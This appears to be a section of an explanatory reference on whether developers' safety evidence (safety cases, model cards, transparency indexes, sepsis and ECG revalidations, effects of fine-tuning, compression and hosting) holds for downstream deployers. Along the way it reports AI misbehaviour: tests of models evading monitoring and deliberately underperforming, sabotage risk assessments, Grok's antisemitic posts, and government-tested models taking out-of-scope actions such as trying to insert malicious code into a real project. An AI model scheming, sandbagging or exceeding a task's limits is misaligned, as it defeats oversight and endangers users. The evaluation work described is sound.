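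Capability results are the part closest to what developers already publish. For RobotCorp, the important addition would be a statement of which changes invalidate them. DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but it set no measurable point at which the case would expire. This worried the reviewers because some abilities that would undermine the case, such as planning and awareness of context, also make a model more useful, and developers are trying to improve them.

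This progress also limits the assurances a package could contain. Barrett and colleagues would welcome a true inability case, one that assumed nothing about oversight, but they expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. A developer could instead argue that its model is safe in any setting because it has no harmful goals, but Barrett and colleagues knew of no component case that does this. Without one, each integrator has to design its own safeguards and show that they are strong enough, which the trial team found difficult even on paper.

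### DeepMind's later documents and another developer's report

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review, though some of its later documents deal with the same issues. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, defines internal deployment as use by Google's employees, not only DeepMind's. It also adds a level of stealth and situational awareness at which Google will assess the risk of "significant but not severe" harm. This brings the framework a little closer to a customer's concerns, but Google still gives no figure for either kind of harm. It also requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of the higher levels associated with severe harm.

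*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) explains that DeepMind's safety team uses the tests to measure what a model can do when nobody is monitoring it, and whether it can evade monitoring on tasks that need difficult reasoning. The results without monitoring could be valuable to a customer, who does not receive Google's monitoring with the model. Google has continued to use the tests, and in November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. RobotCorp could use such figures to judge how capable an agent it had to guard against, if it ran the model in a similar configuration.

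Google's newer reports also cover more topics. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has sections on monitoring, independent testing and deliberate underperformance in tests. One of the reviewers' complaints about the 2025 case concerned underperformance in tests for scheming, but the new report's section on underperformance is part of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

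Anthropic (2025) made a comparable argument about sabotage by its own models in a pilot risk report. The report was organised around numbered claims, including that the models were weak at deception on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic cautioned that it was not highly confident in how well its tests had drawn out the models' abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6.

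A claim about a model's goals could transfer to a customer more easily than a claim about the developer's oversight, because the customer receives the same model. But Anthropic's report examines routes to catastrophic harm, so RobotCorp would still need evidence about losses of $10 million and injuries to individual workers.

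## Audits of model cards and system cards

RobotCorp's team had an unusually detailed safety case. Most customers get only a model card or a system card, and researchers have examined thousands of these documents to see what developers include.

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) describes a framework with sections on the model's intended use, the factors that affect its accuracy, its measured performance and, at the end, ethical considerations. The main readers are the model's users, many of them developers who need to know whether they can responsibly build it into a product. In the triage example, that reader is the software firm, not the nurse. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to nutrition labels and to datasheets for electronic parts.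 The datasheet is the closer comparison, because an engineer reads it before building the part into something else.

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the site gave cards a standard format. Its template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave those sections out, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

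### Cards for open-weight models

Most audits cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their cards are public and easy to collect. In October 2022, Liang and colleagues found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face. Their software searched each card for words that indicated particular sections. It found a section on training in 74% of cards, on limitations in 17% and on evaluation in 15%. Among the cards for the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

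By January 2026, nearly every popular model had a card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the site and counted four things:

| What the developer supplied | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses | 106 | 21.2% |

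Within these 500, popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related keywords. The developer's identity was a better predictor. Meta and Google used many such words, while Alibaba's Qwen team used few. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, which compared the most popular models with everything else on the site. Popularity may help a buyer distinguish serious projects from abandoned ones but be of little use for comparing serious projects.

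A third audit produced a much lower figure. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues identified 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face in June 2024 (*Responsible AI in the OSS*, 2025). Developers had documented an evaluation for 15.9% of them and risks for 2.2%. The gap between 2.2% and 75.2% arises partly because the larger sample includes huge numbers of amateur projects and partly because the two teams measured different things. The higher figure rests on a looser test, but it describes the triage firm's options better because the firm would probably choose a model from the top 500.

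In a subset of 7,902 open-source models with enough information to analyse, Chakraborti and colleagues found that developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to document risks. But among 789 models on a popular public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. Competition for a high rank may draw developers' effort away from describing risks, although a correlation cannot establish this. A firm that picks its model from the top of a leaderboard cannot assume that the developer has documented its limitations thoroughly.

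### What a filled-in field can hide

The looser test in the 500-model audit was a keyword search. Chae and colleagues took their categories from a list of AI risks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and some of their keywords are very general. Their keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include any word that begins with "capabilit", so a developer who praised a model's "strong coding capabilities" would count as mentioning these risks. The audit found such keywords for 256 models, but readers can't tell from that count how many of their cards discuss weapons.

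The search can also miss or misclassify the facts a hospital most needs. A warning that the model "rates elderly patients as less urgent than they are" contains none of the keywords. A warning that nobody had tested the model on a child would count under obscene and abusive content, because "child" is one of that category's keywords. The 75.2% is therefore a rough measure of vocabulary and probably overstates the share of cards with useful safety information.

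*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on whether they omitted each of 11 topics, mentioned it briefly or covered it in detail. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed uses outside the model's scope, but the safety material was often superficial. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model, so a firm comparing several models cannot rely on finding the same information under the same heading in each card.

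Puhlfürß and colleagues examined fewer documents more closely, checking ten model cards against 43 requirements drawn from AI ethics guidelines, documentation frameworks and cards. All ten explained the quality of the data, training process or results, but few described measures to protect security and privacy. Ten cards are too few for a reliable percentage, and the sample may also be better than average because half of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised.

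Even a section with the right heading may be of little use. Among the 100 most popular cards in the 2022 audit, 89% of those with a limitations section included a disclaimer in it, typically a warning that the model was "not intended for production" or was not a clinical diagnostic tool. These disclaimers may protect the developer, but they do not explain how the model fails. Chae and colleagues make the same complaint about warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", which do not describe a test, an observed failure or the conditions under which safety gets worse. Model-building tools, rather than developers, appeared to have generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact that Liang and colleagues found.

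The triage firm could test a specific entry such as "the model tends to underrate frequent visitors", and the nurse could watch for the problem. An entry such as "the model may make medical errors" would fill the field but wouldn't change what either of them does.

### Transparency scores for closed models

Developers of closed models don't release the weights, so customers depend more on what these companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about whether they have disclosed particular information. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. Two people scored every answer independently, agreed on 89% and settled the rest by discussion.

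IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose system cards this reference discusses most, scored in the middle. Their scores are for Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which newer models have since replaced.

| Group of questions | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks and tests for them | 60% | 20% | 60% |
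| Safeguards in the model and evidence that they work | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Release, versions and changes | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Protections and guidance for customers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Total for all 100 questions | 46 | 41 | 35 |

All three had a published system for naming and retiring versions. Six of the other companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not, which makes it harder for their customers to check that they are using the version they tested.

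Independent checks were even harder. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. Only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and such overlap can inflate scores. Most of these companies had not published enough for the triage firm to rerun their safety tests with its own instructions added.

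The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, after Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the test. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the team made several others stricter because earlier editions had given points for disclosures that were not useful. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Some of the decline in scores is real, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores do not show how much of the decline came from companies disclosing less and how much came from harder questions.

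Information becomes scarcer when another company builds a product on the model. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. The information had to cover the agent as a whole, so a system card for the underlying model was not enough. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). The share was 66% for agents that businesses use to automate their work, the group closest to the triage assistant. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also develop the underlying model.

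HubSpot's Breeze lets a company create agents by filling in templates. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested its security but gives neither the method nor the results. Its software chooses among OpenAI's models automatically, so a customer may struggle to tell which system card applies. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of its agents, and that the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour.

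A company with an empty entry in this index may have run the test and shared the results only with customers under contract. The team gave all the companies four weeks to correct its findings, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

### What a completeness score leaves out

Two audits can reach very different conclusions about the same company. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documents for 50 AI models, for less than $3 in total, and xAI scored about 80%, near the top. The Transparency Index gave xAI 14 out of 100. The audits weight topics differently. About a third of the Index's questions concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, while the automated audit gives 45% of its marks for safety evaluation and critical risks. The weighting cannot fully explain the gap, because the Index also gave xAI no points for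 risks. The Index assessed the older Grok 3, and xAI may have published more about its later models. The automated graders may also have given higher marks for the same information.

Neither score measures what a deployer most needs to know. In the automated audit, a developer that omitted the model's version, its version history and all out-of-scope uses would lose only six points out of 100. The hospital needs those facts to tell whether a test report applies to its ward. The Transparency Index covers versions, but none of its 100 questions is about whether the developer has listed the known reasons its safety conclusions might be wrong.

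Both audits also give credit for disclosure without checking whether the information is true. OpenAI's first HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra, which the company later corrected, would have received full credit.

### Three questions for recent system cards

A deployer needs to know which configuration the developer tested, what must be true for the results to hold, and which doubts remain. Of these three, recent documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cover the configuration best, but matching it to a product may take a lot of work.

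Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one model in two configurations with different safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5 to be similar because they are "the same underlying model". This inference is reasonable for tendencies the model learned in training, but weaker for the finished product, because Fable 5's additional safeguards can change what a customer receives.

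One set of safeguards limited the model's help with developing advanced language models. According to an online comment that quotes the first version of the *System Card*, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", so a company doing such work could have received weaker answers without knowing why. Two days after publication, Anthropic revised the card to describe a safeguard that switches to an Opus model, another in the Claude family. A customer who had saved the original card now had an outdated description of the product, and some answers would come from a different model than the one whose scores the customer had read.

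The same revision relabelled figures that had carried the wrong model's name and corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. Anthropic listed these small errors openly, but they still matter to anyone who copied the original details into a safety case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions keeps the two-configuration arrangement and explains it in the opening summary, where a buyer can easily find it.

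In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also discloses that it ran its main safety tests without the product's safeguards. Google publishes some of its safety evidence in reports separate from its model cards, so a deployer may need to read several documents to learn what Google tested.

Conditions of use are harder to find. Wan and colleagues gave all three companies full marks for protections and guidance for customers, so the companies do give general advice on responsible use. A condition of use is more specific, because it connects one safety claim to one fact about the customer's system. Barrett and colleagues had to work out for themselves that DeepMind's claim about scheming depended on Google's own oversight. Customers who run GPT-5.6 at high reasoning effort have to notice for themselves that its August safety scores do not cover that setting.

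Developers admit some unresolved doubts, as DeepMind did in its safety case and Anthropic did in its 2025 risk report. But readers can miss a doubt when one card relies on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its conclusion about risk partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Any weakness in that earlier judgement also weakens the comparison, and a reader would have to open Fable 5's card to look for it.

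Those cards are long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, a regular reader of system cards notes that the card under review is 319 pages long and that at some point one has to skip things. Reading it all at two minutes a page would take more than ten hours, and the hospital's purchasing office is unlikely to do that for one component of one product.

Even specialists miss published information. For six companies that had not submitted their own reports to the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues searched for the information both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed for 13 of the 100 questions per company, while the team found material that the agent had missed for eight. The agent also returned irrelevant passages, so experts still had to check its work. A hospital could use such a tool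 to search a long card, but it would need someone who could recognise a wrong answer.

### How a licence can undercut a use policy

Documents can also contradict each other. A developer may publish a policy that forbids certain uses and then release the model under a licence that allows them.

Suppose the triage firm had built its assistant on an open-weight model. The developer's website has a policy against medical use without human review, but the model is released under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work and does not mention the policy. Another company adapts the model for medical notes and republishes it with only the licence attached, as Apache 2.0 permits. The triage firm downloads this version and finds no restriction on medical use in the licence, so the developer's warning does not reach it.

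Chae and colleagues found permissive open-source licences on 61.4% of the 500 models, including 223 under Apache 2.0. They argue that a separate usage policy has little legal force alongside such a licence, because the licence sets out all the conditions for redistribution and does not require users to accept further terms. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website only links to without giving users proper notice. Alibaba applies permissive licences to its Qwen models and has a usage policy, but the model cards do not mention it, so the audit left Qwen out of its count of use policies. Including Qwen would raise the share of models with a policy from 21% to 40%, but a firm that read only the card and the licence would not learn of the policy.

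Some developers put the restrictions in the licence, as Meta does for Llama. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that would do the same and refer to the model card. This would help the restrictions stay attached to the model when it is passed on. They would still be hard to enforce, because developers can rarely see what people do with downloaded weights and it is uncertain whether copyright protects the weights.

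A use policy is also a poor substitute for a condition of use, because the major policies mostly prohibit illegal, harmful or deceptive behaviour. The hospital could comply fully with such a policy and still introduce the one-tap night screen that makes the assistant dangerous.

### New formats and the case against more paperwork

Chae and colleagues also offer a template for a "safety card", on which developers list the model's access to tools, assumptions about deployment, known failures and anything they did not test. Developers also report how the model responded to realistic attempts at misuse, with the test's size and date. The card includes a notice that the results apply only to that release, and that anyone who modifies the model must test it again. This is much closer to what an integrator needs than a general disclaimer.

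The template emphasizes a model's origins and makes safety benchmark scores optional, because Chae and colleagues consider origins more important. If one model generated training examples for another, for instance, the second may have picked up the first one's behaviors. A hospital would probably want the benchmark scores too, since a model's origins don't show how often it underrates a patient.

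Other formats record only a system's origins. An AI bill of materials, which the Linux Foundation has proposed, lists the outside components that went directly into a system. It could help the software firm discover that a product contains a model version the developer is about to retire. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) also traces the models and datasets that influenced those components. It distinguishes 13 ways in which one model or dataset can influence another, such as supplying training data, filtering it or grading a model's answers. For 15 families of models, it documents 2,778 of these connections, recorded by hand, some of them nine steps removed from the finished model.

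Such connections can cause faults. Hong and colleagues learned from Claude 4's technical report that Anthropic had inadvertently trained an early version on false statements generated by Claude 3, and that the new model repeated them. A developer who knows about this kind of link can check it as a possible cause when a strange error appears.

But a map can include only what somebody has disclosed. The map for OLMo 3, an open model family, has 1,357 connections, almost half the total for the whole project. This may partly reflect how much its developer reveals, so a simple map could mean that the model is simple or that its developer disclosed little. A map also does not show which connections matter, so the triage firm could study all 1,357 and learn nothing about frequent visitors.

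Mamirov and colleagues recommend a shorter, machine-readable format with 20 to 30 essential fields, so that customers can compare models automatically. They oppose creating a new standard because developers already face several competing ones and might not adopt another. Their approach could solve the problem of 97 names for the same section, but developers could still fill the standard fields with uninformative text.

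A broader objection to demanding more documents comes from the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argued in 2011 that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people while adding costs and crowding out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This reply is reasonable for the software firm, less so for the hospital, and hardly applies to the nurse. Chae and colleagues also concede that their template should avoid overwhelming readers, but it has nine numbered sections and dozens of boxes.

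Another objection is that developers write their own cards and have reasons to flatter their models. Chae and colleagues think selective disclosure would be harder if the card, the policy and the licence had to agree. This requirement would expose contradictions like the one between a medical-use policy and Apache 2.0, but not a test the developer left out of all three documents. Chae and colleagues therefore also suggest outside audits and checks by the websites that host models.

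The work needed to produce a card depends on what goes into it. In a 2022 experiment, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged nearly 600 words, and each took a Hugging Face employee about 40 minutes to write. Downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. This gives developers some incentive to write cards, but it does not show whether anyone used the models more safely. The 40 minutes covered only the writing. A card that warned the triage firm about frequent visitors would also require someone to collect suitable patient records, run the model on them and compare its suggestions with what happened to the patients.

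## Measurements: do test results hold after a system is changed or moved?

A model card can accurately describe a system that differs from the one a hospital uses. Researchers can measure how much the difference affects test results by repeating a test in a new place, or by running it before and after a change to the system.

### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, built a model that scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. By 2021 it was running in hundreds of hospitals. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

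Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it set off alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alert could help most.

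The move to Michigan does not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also changed what they measured. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, and clinicians miss some cases. The triage firm's figure of 94% agreement with senior nurses has the same weakness.

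Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also miss more than 67% of cases, and it would not change the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

Other hospitals could not assume that Michigan's figure applied to them either. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up study that found the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

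### The second version of the model

In 2022, Epic released a new version that a hospital can train further on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, which had all first trained it on local data (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The new version also beat the old one at every site. Epic's accuracy claim held up well this time, but other figures varied much more.

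| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The model's ability to rank patients carried over between Michigan and Emory, but the score threshold for alerts did not. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Emory would have had many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14.

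The last row of the table comes from a condition of use. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. Hospitals differ in how quickly they take and process blood. At Michigan, the good AUC leaves out almost a third of sepsis cases.

Results also depend on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals that were running the model without local training. The common method counts each patient once, using their highest score before sepsis began, or their highest of the whole stay if they never developed it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging each prediction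 by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because alerts arrive one at a time.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this because they calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that such a mute also lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the mute hides the alerts closer to onset. A hospital could therefore make an adequate model nearly useless by changing one workflow setting.

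Local training may protect against some of this. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions from a locally trained version, but the calculation differs from Tuttle's, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of training. The researchers ran the model at nine Massachusetts hospitals for more than five months, recording its scores for 198,494 visits and stays without showing them to staff. With one score per patient, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition they had used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. They detected no decline in accuracy over the period.

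The hospital could also use a silent run to choose the triage assistant's settings and find its weaknesses before a wrong suggestion reached a nurse, but it would not learn how nurses react to suggestions.

### Medical AI that kept its accuracy

Some systems lose very little accuracy when they are moved. The Mayo Clinic developed an algorithm that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect hearts that pump weakly. Developers then rebuilt it in a different programming framework and changed the definition of weak pumping to match current guidelines. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested the rebuilt version at four other US institutions. It detected 84.5% of weakly pumping hearts and correctly cleared 83.6% of the others, compared with 86.3% and 85.7% for the original.

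These figures exclude 2,040 of the 16,000 recordings, which the software rejected for failing its quality checks. Most came from machines with an incompatible filter setting. When Carter and colleagues counted every rejection as a wrong answer, the detection rate fell to 76.5%, below the 80% they had required. Rejecting an unsuitable recording is still much safer than guessing, since the software enforces a condition of use that a manual could only describe. But a hospital whose machines have an incompatible filter setting would get few of the benefits.

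The product's maker, Anumana, paid for the study, and the Mayo Clinic analysed the data. Other teams have had similar results with comparable algorithms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five external tests covering 101,875 patients and found that the algorithms detected 86% of cases and correctly cleared 79% of the other patients. According to *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, the sepsis model Sepsis Watch also performed well across several health systems, but such results remain uncommon.

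Results in radiology are less encouraging. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six models with both internal and external tests, and all six did somewhat worse on outside data. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* found that commercial products detected 77% of fractures, against 88% for non-commercial ones. These were different products, so the gap does not measure how much performance drops when a system is moved. But researchers had tested all the commercial products on outside data and only some of the non-commercial ones, so the 88% may overstate how well the non-commercial ones would do on outside data.

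An overall figure can also hide large differences between tasks. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested one product at its factory settings on X-rays of 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria. The product found 91% of visible fractures but only 64% of cases of partial lung collapse. The fracture figure rests on 32 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 76%.

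### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The triage firm might fine-tune its model on thousands of ordinary medical notes. Experiments with open-weight models suggest that the developer's safety results may no longer hold afterwards, even though none of the notes would encourage bad behaviour.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes fine-tuning versions of Llama 3 on 100 harmless examples. Two versions that had refused every harmful request in the test beforehand complied with 59.6% and 85.7% of them afterwards. The same trend appeared with a second set of examples and with another model family, Qwen2.5. Other abilities, such as answering science questions, declined much less. A firm that checked only whether its fine-tuned model could still answer medical questions would probably miss the drop in refusals.

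*DataShield* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to a greater general willingness to comply, and reports that the model still recognises harmful requests. If so, a test of whether the model can label dangerous requests would give a reassuring result even though the model answers them.

Further training can make a model less safe even when the training data has nothing to do with safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports safety losses in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics, computer code or the sentiment of sentences. It treats these losses as a kind of forgetting and tests training methods designed to limit them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety results also become less consistent after fine-tuning, so one good score is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe.

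Several of these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in the newest commercial models. The tests also measure refusals of harmful requests, which matter less in triage than underrating how sick a patient is. The results are still a good reason not to apply a developer's safety scores to a fine-tuned model.

### Compressed models

Companies often compress a model so that it runs faster and on cheaper computers. The usual method, quantization, stores each of the model's internal numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This rounds the numbers, which slightly alters every calculation.

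Compression does not affect safety in a consistent direction. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that compression can make a model refuse less or refuse more, and that 4-bit versions sometimes kept or improved a model's trustworthiness. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) also notes that the direction found in audits varies by model and method. In its own tests, 4-bit versions of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, shifted under different test conditions. An integrator therefore cannot apply a result for one compressed model to another.

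Averages can also hide changes. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 test requests. After compression, it answers 40 that it used to refuse and refuses 40 that it used to answer. The refusal rate is still 90%, but 80 responses have changed, and the 40 new answers may be dangerous. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which studies compression of a model's working memory, uses a better design. It tracks 1,894 individual prompts to see which ones flip, and includes 450 safe requests that look unsafe, to detect whether a model has started refusing too much.

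Some flips would occur even without compression, because safety results also vary between repeated runs. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* therefore compares compressed models with models whose numbers contain other errors of matching size, to help separate the effects of quantization from those of any small disturbance. A hospital only needs to know whether the assistant got worse, whatever the reason.

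### One open model on many hosts

A model can behave differently when an integrator changes the company that runs it, even if the weights stay the same. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many hosting companies sell access to them. After complaints about quality, Moonshot built a test of tool calls, the requests a model sends to other software. For example, the triage assistant would use a tool call to fetch a patient's record.

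Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from November 2025 for two models. Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each host and checked, among other things, what share of the resulting tool calls had a valid format. On its own service the share was 100% for both models. Seven outside hosts appear under the same name in both tests:

| Host | K2 0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
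| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

Fireworks and SiliconFlow matched Moonshot closely on both models, so changing hosts does not necessarily cause problems. DeepInfra produced no invalid calls with one model, but about one in eight of its calls with the other was invalid. A host's good result with one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

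Moonshot also measured whether each host's version called tools on the same requests as the official service. A model's outputs vary at random, so Moonshot first compared runs of its own service with each other. For K2 0905 the average similarity was 84%, where 100% is a perfect match, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. Groq scored 69.5%, but a buyer who checked only the format of its tool calls would have missed the difference, because every call had a valid format.

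Moonshot sells access to its own models and benefits when rivals look unreliable. It has published the testing software and half the test data, so others can check the results. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* also independently describes what can go wrong. An engineer ran K2 0905 on vLLM, a free program for serving models, and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service.

The main cause was that vLLM had dropped a setting as a security precaution. Without it, the model received no signal that its turn had begun and often just continued the user's text. Moonshot's service, unlike vLLM, also tidied up the labels on earlier tool calls before the model saw them. Fixes to the model's files raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000, but nearly a quarter of all calls were still invalid. Sometimes the model tried to use tools it had not been offered. Moonshot's service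 blocks such calls with a component that did not come with the weights. The 100% score was for the model together with helper software that an outside host might not know existed.

These tests cover tool calls and do not measure safety directly. But tool calls affect safety for the triage firm, because an assistant that fails to fetch a patient's record may rate a serious case without seeing the history.

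### A change of instructions at xAI

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI said in a public statement that an update to software upstream of the chatbot had brought back a set of old instructions. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The update was live for 16 hours.

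According to xAI, the cause was independent of the underlying language model. A customer who checked the model's version would have seen nothing unusual. xAI had an interest in blaming a temporary mistake instead of its model, but it described experiments that isolated the instructions responsible. The company could have run similar experiments before the update went live.

New instructions can also improve a system, as Benning and colleagues' triage tests suggest, but the old score is out of date either way.

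### Government tests with safeguards off

A deployer may also rely on results from a government tester, which has no product to sell. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks to measure how well they could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the models internet access to learn what they could do for a capable attacker.

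*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the limits of the task in 122 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. A company that uses the same model with filters on and no internet access has a different configuration, so it cannot treat that rate as an estimate of its own risk, and neither can the triage firm.

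The results are more useful as an upper limit on what the model can do. If a model fails at an attack with the filters off and good tools, it will probably also fail with the filters on. This inference holds only if the testers drew out the model's full ability and made enough attempts, and if the deployer adds no tools that the testers did not provide. Ten failures in a row would rule out only success rates above about 26%.

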